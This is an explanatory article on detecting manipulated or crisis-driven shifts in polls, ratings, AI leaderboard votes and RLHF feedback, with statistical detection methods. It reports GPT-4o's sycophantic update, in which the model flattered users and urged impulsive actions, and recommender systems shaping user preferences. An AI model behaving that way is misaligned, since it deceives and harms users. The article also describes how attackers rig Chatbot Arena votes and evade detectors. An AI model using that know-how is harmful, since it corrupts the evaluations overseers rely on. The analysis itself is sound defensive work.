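# Detecting manipulated or crisis-induced shifts in aggregate preference signals

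## What can move a measure of what people want

Governments, companies and researchers often need to know what a large group of people wants. They cannot ask everyone about everything, so they use aggregate preference signals, which are numbers or rankings built from many people's answers, votes, ratings or choices and taken to show what the group wants. Examples include the share of poll respondents who back a policy, the average rating of a product, and a ranking that adds up thousands of votes. Developers of AI systems also use these signals, both to train models and to choose the rules that the models follow.

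A shift is a change in a signal that exceeds its ordinary sampling noise. It may happen because people changed their minds, an attack or epidemic frightened them, different people answered, or someone deliberately caused the change. The figure alone looks the same in every case, and researchers disagree about how to tell the cases apart. Some study how quickly a signal rises and falls back. Others look for sources that move suspiciously in step, want proof of where each answer came from, or question the same people again and compare their answers with earlier ones. Sceptics doubt that detection is reliable enough and would rather limit the effect of any sudden shift.

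### Four kinds of signal

The most familiar measure of what people want is the opinion poll, in which a pollster asks a sample of people a question and reports the percentage who gave each answer. For example, the Pew Research Center (2001) asked 868 Americans between 14 and 17 September 2001 whether the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism, and 55% said yes.

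Ratings, such as a shopper's four stars or a chatbot user's thumbs-up, come from people who choose to give them rather than from a drawn sample, so the average reflects only those people.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes how Chatbot Arena, a public website, ranks the language models behind chatbots. A user types a prompt, receives answers from two models whose names are hidden, and votes for the better answer. The site turns millions of these votes into a ranking with a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each language model a strength score. The gap between two scores predicts how often one language model will beat the other.

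The comparisons that developers use to train AI systems look much like leaderboard votes. Annotators mark which of two answers to a prompt they prefer, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by scoring answers. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rests on assumptions that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) set out in *Position*: that people have a preference about the answers, that the task captures it, and that adding up the choices recovers what the group wants. They find these assumptions reasonable when one answer is plainly better, but much shakier when the question is about values.

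### A jump of 18 points

Suppose a company lets public opinion decide whether its AI assistant should help a government with bulk surveillance when asked, meaning the collection of data on whole populations rather than on named suspects. Each week, 1,000 people answer the question. Support stays at 40% until an attack happens, and is 58% the week after.

The company is invented, but both parts of the story are plausible. In April 1995, just after the Oklahoma City bombing, 49% of Americans polled thought it necessary to give up civil liberties. The Pew Research Center's record shows the figure at 30% in March 1996 and 29% in April 1997, before it rose to 55% in September 2001. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company behind ChatGPT surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave,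 and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements.

### Five causes

Sampling noise is the easiest cause to rule out. With 1,000 randomly sampled answers a week and true support of 40%, the standard error of a weekly figure is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points, so roughly 95% of weekly figures fall within 3 points of true support. The standard error of the difference between two weeks is about 2.2 points. An 18-point jump is about eight times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

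Individual people are noisier than totals. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked more than 400 people, over three to five sessions, which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated the same six pairs in every session. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a large total, these inconsistencies cancel out if people err equally in both directions, but they don't always. In one set of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale, and dropping the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6%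 of prompts.

A composition effect is a change in the total that occurs because different people answered, rather than because anyone changed their mind. The 2012 US presidential race is a well-documented example. Barack Obama led Mitt Romney 51–42 in a Pew survey in mid-September, but the two were tied at 46 after Obama's poor first debate. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues (2016) noted that the share of respondents who recalled voting for Obama in 2008 had also fallen, from 47% to 42%. Either the debate had changed people's memories or the second survey had reached more Republicans.

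One study tracked support for Obama after a debate with Romney, using a panel of 83,283 Xbox users who had answered at least once before the debate and had stated their party and past vote when they signed up. After the usual adjustment for demographics, Obama's support fell six points. After a further adjustment for party, ideology and past vote, the fall shrank to two or three points, and the researchers estimated that only 0.5% of people had moved from Obama to Romney. In a reply to a critic on Good Authority, a political-science site, they granted that large swings in opinion do occur in other settings. Opinion on surveillance after an attack may well be one example.

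A composition effect is unlikely to explain the whole jump from 40% to 58%. If nobody changed their mind, supporters of surveillance would have to become about twice as likely to answer, relative to opponents, as they were a week earlier. But if they became only a fifth more likely, measured support would still rise to about 44%. Age could matter too. In Pew Research Center's *American Psyche Reeling From Terror Attacks*, just 40% of people under 30 thought that restricting civil liberties would be necessary, so a sample with too few young people would have overstated support.

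A crisis-induced shift happens when a shock such as an attack, a war or an epidemic changes real people's answers, whether or not the change lasts. These changes don't follow one pattern. Pew Research Center's *Eight Years After 9/11, Fewer See Need to Sacrifice Liberties for Safety* (2009) reported that the share of Americans who saw such a need fell from 55% in 2001 to 40% in January 2007 and 27% in 2009. *Ten Years After 9/11* (Heimlich, 2011) reported 40% again. The London bombings of July 2005 happened during the fieldwork for a large British survey. *Wait and see?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2021) found that approval of limits on privacy and procedural rights didn't change in the first week, then rose over the following weeks and settled at a higher level.

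An engineered shift is one that someone causes deliberately, by faking signals, covertly persuading real people, or staging or exploiting a crisis. Faking is the easiest to quantify. In the surveillance example, 300 false "yes" answers among the week's 1,000 would be enough, since 40% of the other 700 adds 280, for a total of 580. On Chatbot Arena, an attacker must first identify which model wrote an answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* shows that simple word counts can do this with over 95% accuracy on well-chosen prompts. The attacker then votes for or against the target model whenever it appears. Moving one model from second place to first took 696 such votes, but about 45,000 interactions, because the attacker had to wait for the right model to appear. All this was in an offline simulation. Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no real attempt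 at the time, already had some protection against bots, and were adding logins.

The remaining cause is genuine value change. A working definition is a change that the same people still endorse after the shock has passed and they know what produced it. Philosophers dispute whether "genuine" can be defined at all, but an investigator can check these two conditions. The change need not be slow. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) lists abrupt shifts in people's circumstances, along with cultural drift and generational change, as ways in which values move. Ghafouri and colleagues draw some further signs of a real preference from survey research. Such a preference stays stable over time, survives a rewording of the question, predicts what people do and fits their related attitudes. Stability is hard to use as a test when the question is whether people have changed. Keswani and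 colleagues want an AI system to follow a change that comes from reflection and ignore one that comes from fatigue, but they concede that records of people's choices reveal little about how and why a preference changed.

The company with the assistant cannot apply the working definition in the week of the jump, because the shock has not yet passed.

### When several causes act at once

A rise in support can be both crisis-induced and engineered. For example, a real attack can frighten people, and officials who already wanted a surveillance programme can run a covert campaign in the days that follow. A change that began as manipulation can also become genuine by the working definition, if someone the campaign persuaded learns a year later who paid for it, thinks the matter over and still agrees. Someone else might learn the same facts and drop the view.

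AI systems can also change preferences in ways that are hard to classify. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if developers define success as satisfying the preferences people express, they cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites earlier work on recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees next and can acquire an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. This may happen without anyone intending it, so "engineered" describes the change poorly, but it is hardly a free change of mind either.

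A detector that assigns one cause to each shift is likely to mislead, because a shift can have several causes. In an 18-point shift, four points might come from changes in who answered, two from fake accounts and twelve from frightened people, some of whom will hold the same view a year later.

### What a detector can find out

People use detectors to find out whether a signal moved, whether its sources are real, and whether people will stand by their answers, often without separating the three questions. An analyst can tell whether the signal moved by comparing it with its baseline, which is its level and variability before the shock. Checking whether the sources are real requires evidence about the accounts, the respondents and how their answers reached the count. Finding out whether people will stand by their answers requires asking them again.

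The answers to these questions can differ in practice. In 2012 the polls moved and the respondents were real, but few voters had changed sides. In the surveillance poll, 300 false answers would move the signal just as far, but there would be no real people to follow up with. If a check finds no fake accounts, the company learns only that people gave the answers, and it could easily mistake that for evidence of a settled wish.

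Detectors also make mistakes, and three figures help describe them. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. If it raises an alarm in 10 of 200 ordinary weeks, the rate is 5%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are what the detector looks for. If investigators confirm manipulation behind 5 of 20 alarms, precision is 25%. The base rate is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are what the detector looks for. If 3 of 300 past shifts were engineered, the base rate is 1%. When manipulation is rare, a detector with a low false positive rate can still have low precision, because even a small share of the innocent cases can outnumber the manipulated ones.

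### Whether to update

The company still has to decide how to respond to the 58% support. If it follows the majority, the assistant will switch from refusing to complying. If the mood then passes, the assistant will already have helped gather data, and no later poll can undo that. But if people really have changed their minds and the company keeps the old rule, it overrules most of its public on a question of their own safety. The company could instead average the last four weeks, which would put support at 44.5% now and, if the new level held, above 50% in the third week. Averaging would delay any switch by two weeks but wouldn't show why support changed.

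In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. In a trial before launch, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and completed the release on 25 April. The new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began a full rollback on 28 April.

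In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the bad update to several changes, so the clicks were only one of its causes. Nothing in the account suggests that any of the clicks were fake, so a search for bots would probably have found nothing and would not have stopped the update. The mistake was to treat a click of approval as a sign of what users wanted in the long term. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

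## The view that speed and decay reveal the cause

Some researchers hold that an analyst can infer the cause of a shift from how quickly it rises and fades. On this view, an outside event, such as a news report or a bombing, produces a sudden peak and a fast fall. A change that spreads from person to person builds up before its peak and fades slowly afterwards. Physicists who study these patterns call peaks with an outside cause exogenous and peaks that grow within the population endogenous.

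Deschâtres and Sornette give an example of each in *The Dynamics of Book Sales*. On 4 June 2002 the New York Times recommended *Strong Women Stay Young*, a health book, and the next day the book climbed from an Amazon sales rank in the 2,000s to sixth in under 12 hours. *Heaven and Earth*, a novel by Nora Roberts, peaked later that month with no such article. Its sales rose and fell almost symmetrically over about four months.

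The approach is attractive because it needs only the totals, so an analyst can apply it without knowing who the buyers, voters or respondents were or questioning them again. But the analyst has to notice the shift before interpreting its shape.

### Noticing a shift

A jump from 40% to 58% in the surveillance poll is obvious without a formal test, but small shifts are harder to spot. If support rises by a point and a half and stays there, each weekly figure looks like ordinary noise, and only the long run of slightly high weeks is unusual. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up these small excesses until chance is unlikely to explain the total.

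The analyst converts each week's figure into zₜ, its distance above the baseline in standard errors, and keeps a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The test raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a threshold, h. Subtracting the allowance k every week pulls the total down when support is at its baseline, and the total cannot fall below zero. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, contrasts this with a plain running sum, which wanders further over time even when nothing has changed.

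Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. In the surveillance poll, one standard error is about 1.55 points, so an 18-point jump gives a z of 11.6. The total goes from 0 to 11.1 in a single week, more than twice the threshold of 5. If support had risen only to 42% and stayed exactly there, z would be about 1.3 each week, and the total would grow by about 0.8 a week and pass the threshold in the seventh week.

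Real figures vary, so statisticians work with average waiting times. At these settings, the test takes an average of 10.4 weeks to detect a sustained rise of one standard error, according to tables from the statistical-software company SAS. If nothing has changed, the average wait for a false alarm is 931 weeks, or about 18 years. Adding a matching test for falls in support halves that wait to 465 weeks. Monitoring more questions adds more false alarms, a problem that *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys.

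Adding up the evidence across weeks detects small shifts much sooner than judging each week alone. Suppose the company instead raised an alarm whenever a single week was at least three standard errors above the baseline. False alarms would be about as rare, at one in 741 weeks, but a sustained rise of one standard error would go unnoticed for 44 weeks on average.

### Delay against false alarms

A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. In the SAS tables, setting h to 4 cuts the average delay in detecting a one-standard-error rise to 8.4 weeks, but false alarms then come every 335 weeks. Setting h to 6 lengthens the delay to 12.4 weeks, and false alarms come every 2,553 weeks. Each extra unit of h therefore adds two weeks of delay and makes false alarms a little over 2.7 times rarer.

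The mathematics behind this exchange goes back to Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*. Lorden required the average wait for a false alarm to be at least γ periods, and looked for the test with the shortest delay under that constraint. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains that no test minimises the expected delay for every possible starting date of the change. Lorden therefore minimised the delay in the worst case. When γ is large, the best achievable delay is approximately

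log γ / I

Here log is the natural logarithm, and I is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change one observation gives on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, I = d²/2 for a rise of d standard errors, so a rise of one standard error gives half a unit of evidence a week. At that rate, making false alarms e (about 2.7) times rarer adds one unit to log γ and two weeks to the delay, which is the pattern in the SAS tables.

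*Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) cites a proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion for every choice of γ, provided that the analyst knows how the signal behaves before and after the change. For a poll with bell-curve noise, the optimal test for a rise sets k to half the rise that the analyst wants to catch.

Because the weekly evidence is d²/2, halving the size of a shift cuts that evidence to a quarter, which helps a patient manipulator. At the common settings, the test takes 38 weeks on average to detect a rise of half a standard error, or about 0.8 points, and 142 weeks to detect a rise of 0.4 points. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) revisits Lorden's result for this kind of opponent, whose altered signal gets closer to the unaltered one as the analyst demands fewer false alarms.

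These figures also depend on an accurate baseline. Mei (2006) observed in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* that most research in the field fixes the false-alarm rate for a given distribution before the change. A company that estimated its baseline from four weeks of polling could easily be wrong by half a standard error. If true support were that much higher than the estimate, the test would treat the error as a shift, and false alarms would come every 38 weeks instead of every 931.

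The SAS averages also assume that each week's noise is independent of the previous week's. ISO's standard *Control charts* lists outliers and dependence between successive figures among the special situations for CUSUM. Opinion polls are likely to have both, so a company would do better to set its threshold from its own past polls than from a table.

### Waiting times and cascades

An alarm shows that a signal has moved, but explaining why requires a theory of how populations respond to events. The physicist Didier Sornette and his collaborators have developed the best-known one, which he reviews in *Endogenous versus Exogenous Origins of Crises*. The theory combines delays in individual behaviour with cascades from one person to the next.

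People rarely act the moment something prompts them. A reader might see a book review in March, buy the book in April and mention it to a friend in June. A memory kernel describes these delays by giving the relative chance that a prompt at time 0 leads directly to an action at time t. In Sornette's model the kernel falls as 1/t^(1+θ), where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that researchers estimate from data. Most people who respond do so early, but the kernel has a long tail, so a few respond very late.

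Each action can prompt others. The branching ratio, n, is the average number of further actions that one action triggers directly. One initial purchase leads, on average, to a total of 1/(1−n) purchases, counting itself and all later generations. That makes two purchases if n is 0.5 and ten if n is 0.9.

Cascades prolong the response because each generation adds its own delays to those of the generation before. When n is close to 1, which physicists call critical, the total response to a single push falls only as 1/t^(1−θ). If n is below 1, the chains eventually die out and the steeper decay of 1/t^(1+θ) returns, after a time proportional to 1/(1−n)^(1/θ). With θ at 0.4, that time is about 56 times longer when n is 0.9 than when n is 0.5.

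A peak can also occur without any large push. Small prompts arrive all the time, and occasionally enough of them coincide for their effects to pile up. Sornette and Helmstetter, in *Endogeneous Versus Exogeneous Shocks in Systems with Memory*, derived the average shape of such a peak. If K(t) is the population's total response to a single push, cascades included, then activity at time t after an endogenous peak is proportional to

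∫ K(t+u) K(u) du

where u runs from 0 to infinity. Each value of u stands for small prompts that arrived that long before the peak. Prompts contribute to the peak in proportion to K(u), so a large peak usually means that more of them than normal arrived at the times when K(u) gives them most weight. The other factor, K(t+u), is the effect they still have at time t after the peak.

When K(t) falls as 1/t^(1−θ), and θ is below one half, the integral falls as 1/t^(1−2θ). This is slower than the response to a single push, because the prompts that created the peak had been spreading through the population for some time. Before the peak, average activity follows the same curve in reverse. The model thus predicts a symmetrical rise and fall around an endogenous peak, and a sudden jump followed by a gradual decline for an exogenous one.

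### Tests on books and videos

Deschâtres and Sornette tested these predictions on about 14,000 books. Amazon kept its sales figures secret, so they estimated sales from its published rankings. They found 1,013 usable peaks, 138 of which had declines that closely fitted a power law, 1/t^p. The exponents, p, clustered around 0.7 and 0.4. Both fit a θ of about 0.3, since 1−θ is then 0.7 and 1−2θ is 0.4.

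They then checked whether the rise before each peak matched the fall after it. They used only 30 clear-cut peaks, with sales either more than 30 times or less than twice the average of the previous four days. As predicted, the average exponent was about 0.7 for sudden peaks and about 0.4 for gradual ones. When they relaxed the criteria to include 270 peaks, the exponent for sudden peaks dropped to 0.54, while the exponent for gradual peaks stayed at 0.4. The two kinds of peak are therefore much harder to tell apart in less clear-cut cases.

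Crane and Sornette (2008) ran a far larger test in *Robust dynamic classes revealed by measuring the response function*, tracking views of nearly 5 million YouTube videos over eight months. About 90% of the videos had little activity or fluctuated at random. The other 10%, roughly 500,000, had bursts of views that faded along a power law. Crane and Sornette sorted these by the share of each video's views that fell on its busiest day, then measured how quickly views declined.

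| Origin in the model | Views on the peak day | Predicted exponent | Most common exponent found | Daily views ten days after the peak, relative to one day after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside push, little sharing | 80–100% | 1+θ | 1.4 | 4% |
| Outside push, much sharing | 20–80% | 1−θ | 0.6 | 25% |
| Word of mouth | 0–20% | 1−2θ | 0.2 | 63% |

Crane and Sornette call videos "junk" when people shared them little and nearly all the views came from those who responded directly to the outside push. They suggest spam or chance as possible causes of the burst. "Quality" videos also started with an outside push, but viewers then passed them on. "Viral" videos spread by word of mouth from the beginning. Viral videos averaged the most total views, at 33,693, and junk videos the fewest, at 16,524.

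A single value of θ, 0.4 ± 0.1, accounts for all three exponents, which is good evidence for the model. However, part of the agreement comes from the sorting. If views fall steeply after a peak, a large share of them must land on the peak day, whatever caused the burst. A stronger check was to group the videos by their rate of decline and look at their views before the peak. Views had built up noticeably for videos with exponents near 0.2, but hardly at all for the others.

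Crane and Sornette inferred the cause of each burst from its shape. YouTube gave some videos an outside push at a definite time by featuring them, but the paper doesn't report checking the inferred causes against a list of featured videos. The study therefore shows that bursts come in different shapes that fit the model, but not how often a burst's shape identifies the right cause.

Crane and Sornette illustrate this view with two examples from web searches. Searches for "tsunami" jumped after the Asian disaster of December 2004 and then declined, a clear case of an outside shock. Searches for "Harry Potter movie" rose before a film's release and fell almost symmetrically afterwards, which they attribute to word of mouth. But a studio had set the release date and presumably advertised the film for weeks beforehand, so the pattern may not reveal the cause.

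Deschâtres and Sornette found this problem in their sales data. Sales of a *Star Wars* book grew during a long advertising campaign for the film, and sales of a Stephen King novel grew in the weeks between the announcement that he would receive a major literary award and the ceremony. Both books had the slow build-up of an endogenous peak but the fast decline of an exogenous one. Sales stayed near their peak for about 20 days, which matched the duration of the publicity. The researchers recognised the mistake because they knew about the publicity. An analyst who didn't know about it and looked only at the build-up would have attributed the sales to word of mouth.

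### When both causes produce the same curve

Reading the cause from the decline works only if the population has a long memory. Sornette and Helmstetter prove this themselves. Suppose that the response to a single push decays exponentially, so that K(t) = e^(−at). The curve after an endogenous peak is then

∫ e^(−a(t+u)) e^(−au) du = e^(−at) / (2a)

This is the same exponential curve multiplied by a constant, so no measurement of the decline would distinguish the two origins. The same holds for a response that falls as 1/t. If the response falls faster than exponentially, endogenous peaks fade sooner than exogenous ones, and an analyst who assumed a long memory would get the causes backwards.

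Sornette and Helmstetter find that when K(t) falls as 1/t^(1+θ), as it does where people share little, endogenous and exogenous peaks eventually decline at that same rate. An exponent of 1.4 is therefore not enough to classify a YouTube burst as caused by an outside push. The absence of a build-up is better evidence, because in their derivation the build-up to an endogenous peak mirrors its decline whatever form K(t) takes.

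That symmetry is an average, and individual cases can look different. In one of their simulations, a single sequence of about 100 events fluctuated so much that the difference in decline was hard to see until they averaged 50 sequences. The company with the surveillance poll can't average this way because it has only one attack and one jump.

Researchers disagree about whether real sales have a long enough memory. Lambiotte and Ausloos, in *Endo- vs. Exo-genous shocks and relaxation rates in book and music "sales"*, argued that an exponential decline to a new steady level describes Amazon rankings as well as a power law does. For *Heaven and Earth*, the exponential curve fitted slightly better, with a typical error of 0.249 on a logarithmic scale against 0.278 for the power law, but they considered the data too imprecise to decide between the two.

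Among 111 shocks to book and music sales, the typical relaxation time was about 7 days for the 55 exogenous shocks and about 13 days for the 56 endogenous ones. The paper's abstract gives the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since the measurements and the conclusion both have exogenous shocks fading faster. The difference in speed supports Sornette's ordering but doesn't establish the reason for it. If every product shared one exponential memory kernel, the two speeds would be equal, so either the memory is longer than an exponential allows or it differs between products. The difference is also between averages, so a peak that fades in ten days could belong to either group.

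The model can be made to fit some results that seem to contradict it. In April 1999 the Danish newspaper Jyllands-Posten published an interview with Sornette and a colleague that included web addresses for their papers. Downloads rose from less than one a day to several tens a day and then declined with an exponent of 0.58, close to the expected 1−θ. After a similar interview on the web, the exponent was about 1. Sornette favors the explanation that the population was further from critical on that occasion. That may be right, but it means that an outside push can produce any exponent from 1−θ to 1+θ, or from 0.6 to 1.4 with the YouTube estimate of θ. This makes the prediction much harder to refute unless researchers can measure n independently.

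### From attention to opinion

Views, sales, downloads and searches measure attention. A site counts each view once, when it happens, whereas a poll records the opinions people hold when asked. A video usually gets fewer new views once the people who want to see it have watched it, even if it changed their minds permanently. If an attack permanently persuaded 180 of every 1,000 people to support surveillance, support in the poll would stay at 58%, with no decline to analyse.

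Sales don't always return to their old level after a spike. The singer Elliott Smith died in October 2003, and his album *Either/Or* rose from an Amazon rank of around 1,800 to 17. Lambiotte and Ausloos found that it then settled at about 500. An analyst who expected the album to return to its old rank would have misjudged how fast sales were declining, because the baseline had moved.

Opinion can also respond slowly to a sudden event, as Epifanio and colleagues found in Britain after the London bombings. Approval of limits on rights rose gradually, which makes the rise look like an endogenous shift. That label could be partly right, since people may have persuaded one another in the meantime, but it would hide the bombings that started the process.

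Sornette describes work with Roehner and Andersen that applied the model to three series following the attacks of 11 September 2001: newspaper articles about attacks on mosques, anti-Arab aggression in California, and the fall in the Dow Jones share index. The estimated exponents were 1.8 ± 0.7, 1.4 ± 0.5 and 2.2 ± 1.6, all compatible with a fast decline after an outside shock. However, the margin for the share index is so wide that it is also compatible with the 0.6 of a "quality" video, and none of the series measures what people wanted.

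If support for surveillance did follow Sornette's curves and stood 18 points above its baseline in the first week, it would be about 8 points above in the fourth week with an exponent of 0.6, and nearly 14 points above with an exponent of 0.2. A poll with a standard error of 1.55 points could probably distinguish the two, but the company would have to wait three weeks and know that its baseline had not changed. The build-up would be harder to examine because Deschâtres and Sornette compared each peak with the four days before it, and a weekly poll could miss a four-day build-up.

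### Outside pushes and manipulation

An analyst who correctly identifies a shift as exogenous still does not know whether anyone engineered it, because exogenous causes include earthquakes, honest news reports, television promotions and purchased votes. In *Collective Response of Human Populations to Large-Scale Emergencies*, Bagrow, Wang and Barabási (2011) studied communication around eight emergencies, including bomb attacks and earthquakes, and found sharp spikes confined to a short time and a small area. Genuine alarm can therefore produce an abrupt onset that an analyst might attribute to bots.

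The rate of decline doesn't distinguish an accidental shock from a planned one either. Lambiotte and Ausloos regard Smith's death as a particularly clean example of an outside shock, because no marketing strategy was behind it. They also studied *Get with the Program*, a book by Oprah Winfrey's personal trainer, which jumped in the rankings each time he appeared on her show. After Smith's death, the rank numbers of his albums initially grew by about 20% a day as sales fell back. After the television appearances, which were planned promotion, the book's rank number grew at a similar rate, about 17% a day.

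Many real shifts have a mixed origin. Sornette concedes that one could deny that any peak is purely endogenous, because some news is always reaching the population. He describes a continuum between a single large push and a stream of small ones. Journalists may notice a book that is spreading by word of mouth and write about it, which gives it a push from outside. A manipulator could also exploit word of mouth by starting a rumour and leaving real people to spread it.

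Anyone who fakes the signals directly can choose the shape of the curve. An attacker who submits 300 false answers for one week and then stops will produce a sudden peak and an immediate fall. If the attacker keeps submitting them at the same rate, support will stay at 58% and look like a lasting change. An attacker who started with a few and added more each week would imitate word of mouth.

Timing is still useful for deciding which shifts to investigate, especially alongside a calendar of events. If support for surveillance jumped in a week with no attack, major news story or change in the survey, the company would have good reason to look for fake answers. This check is less useful after a real attack, because officials could launch a covert campaign in the following days and expect the company to attribute the whole jump to the attack.

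## The view that sources moving together reveal manipulation

A covert campaign that hides behind a real attack may still leave evidence, because someone has to produce the false signals. Some researchers therefore examine the accounts, voters or respondents behind the totals. They reason that independent people differ in when they act, how they word things and what they like, so if several sources are far more alike than chance would explain, one person or organisation probably controls them. Researchers call such similarity coordination. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of it as "unexpected, suspicious, or exceptional similarity" between users.

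A single match is weak evidence of coordination. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) quotes a team that searched for accounts sharing the same web links. The team reasoned that many people share the same link, but without coordination they are unlikely to do so repeatedly and within a short time of one another.

Even repeated matches can be accidental in a large population. Suppose that 1,000 people each share 20 links, chosen independently from a pool of 1,000 equally popular ones. Any two people have about a 1 in 41,500 chance of having five or more links in common. But 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs, so about 12 pairs will match that closely by luck. Real links are not equally popular, which makes accidental matches even more common.

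### Building a coordination network

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues turned this reasoning into a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), with case studies from US elections, the Hong Kong protests, the Syrian civil war and cryptocurrency trading. The analyst first chooses a trace, any recorded behaviour that accounts might share, such as reposting the same message or using the same hashtags. In a study of propaganda against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer rescue group, the trace was a repost within 10 seconds of the original.

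The analyst then draws a network linking each account to the traces it left, and derives from it a second network of accounts only, in which a stronger tie means more similar traces.

Cinelli and colleagues used a closely related procedure on 11 million tweets about the 2019 UK general election. They listed the posts each account had reposted and gave rare posts more weight than popular ones. The usual weight is log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the post. Among 1,000 accounts, a post shared by 500 gets a weight of 0.7, and a post shared by only two gets 6.2. The similarity score for a pair of accounts is 1 if they reposted the same posts in the same proportions, and 0 if they reposted none of the same posts.

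The analyst then compares these scores, only crudely, with what independence predicts. Weighting by rarity removes some of the similarity that popular posts create by chance. The analyst then keeps only the strongest ties, assuming that independent people would rarely produce them. Cinelli and colleagues kept the top 1% and counted every account with such a tie as coordinated. Finally, the analyst extracts clusters, groups of accounts with more ties to one another than to the rest of the network.

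Every dataset has a top 1%, so a procedure that uses a fixed percentage would still have labelled some accounts as coordinated if all the users had acted independently. An investigator can therefore use it to decide which accounts to examine first, but not to determine whether a campaign took place. Pacheco and colleagues left a formal statistical model of independent behaviour to future work.

Results also depend on the trace. Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, compared several traces on two Twitter datasets and found that an analyst who uses only one can miss groups that the others expose. Analysts can't easily tell in advance which trace will be most informative. Merging all the traces into one network blurred some groups together, while requiring a match on every trace risks leaving only the most tightly coordinated accounts. Researchers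 can seldom check which choice gives the right results, because they rarely have a confirmed list of who was coordinating.

### Dense blocks of ratings

Companies that collect ratings and likes face a similar problem. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) explains that phone numbers, internet addresses and time are limited, so fraudsters save money by reusing resources. As a result, their accounts end up rating the same things.

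Ratings can be arranged in a grid with a row for each account and a column for each product. If 50 accounts have filled 900 of the 1,000 cells for a set of 20 products, that block is 90% full. If the same accounts had each rated 20 products at random from a catalogue of 10,000, they would have filled about two of those cells.

CopyCatch, a method that Facebook deployed against fake likes, searches for dense blocks, meaning groups of accounts that liked nearly all of the same pages within a given time window. According to *Spotting Suspicious Link Behavior with fBox* (2014), the analyst sets the size of the attack, the time window and the required density. Fraudsters often like ordinary pages as camouflage, but CopyCatch ignores these extra likes when the account belongs to a dense block. Another method, FRAUDAR, also relies on unusual density.

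Spreading the work over more accounts is a better disguise. In the example, if 500 accounts took turns to produce the 900 ratings, each would rate about two of the 20 products and the block would be only 9% full. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) found that this kind of rotation evaded FRAUDAR and many other density-based methods. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) found that some businesses selling Facebook likes produced obvious bursts, while others escaped detection by avoiding lockstep and liking seemingly random pages. The researchers could still identify the stealthier accounts with high accuracy from what they posted on their timelines.

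With rotation, the fraudster in the example needs ten times as many accounts, so a density detector can make manipulation harder even when it fails to stop it.

The surveillance poll provides very little data for these methods. Each respondent answers one question once, and when support is 58%, two independent people give the same answer 51% of the time. The 300 false answers would form no suspicious pattern unless the company also recorded other data, such as the time of each answer or people's comments in their own words. A leaderboard on which the same user votes many times provides much more evidence.

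### Testing voters on Chatbot Arena

In simulations for *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, roughly a thousand votes were usually enough to move a leading model by one place. One model that already had 77,509 votes was harder to shift, needing 3,125 hostile votes to fall from third to fourth. Models near the bottom have fewer votes and are easier to move. The lowest-ranked model in the simulation needed 381 votes to climb four places.

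The researchers proposed a test for finding the voters responsible. The leaderboard's operator uses past votes to estimate how likely an ordinary user is to vote for each model. If votes are independent, the likelihood L of a user's whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual votes. The test statistic is

T = −2 ln L

A high T means the user made choices that ordinary users seldom make. The operator simulates many ordinary users and finds the share whose T is at least as large as this user's. This share is the p-value, and the operator flags the user if it is below 0.01.

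Suppose a user votes on ten pairs of models, and ordinary users choose the stronger model in each pair 80% of the time. A user who chooses the stronger model eight times has a T of 10.0, which is unremarkable. A user who chooses it four times has a T of 21.1. The test flags this user because 0.6% of ordinary users would score that high. A user who chooses the stronger model all ten times has a T of 4.5, the lowest possible value, and always passes.

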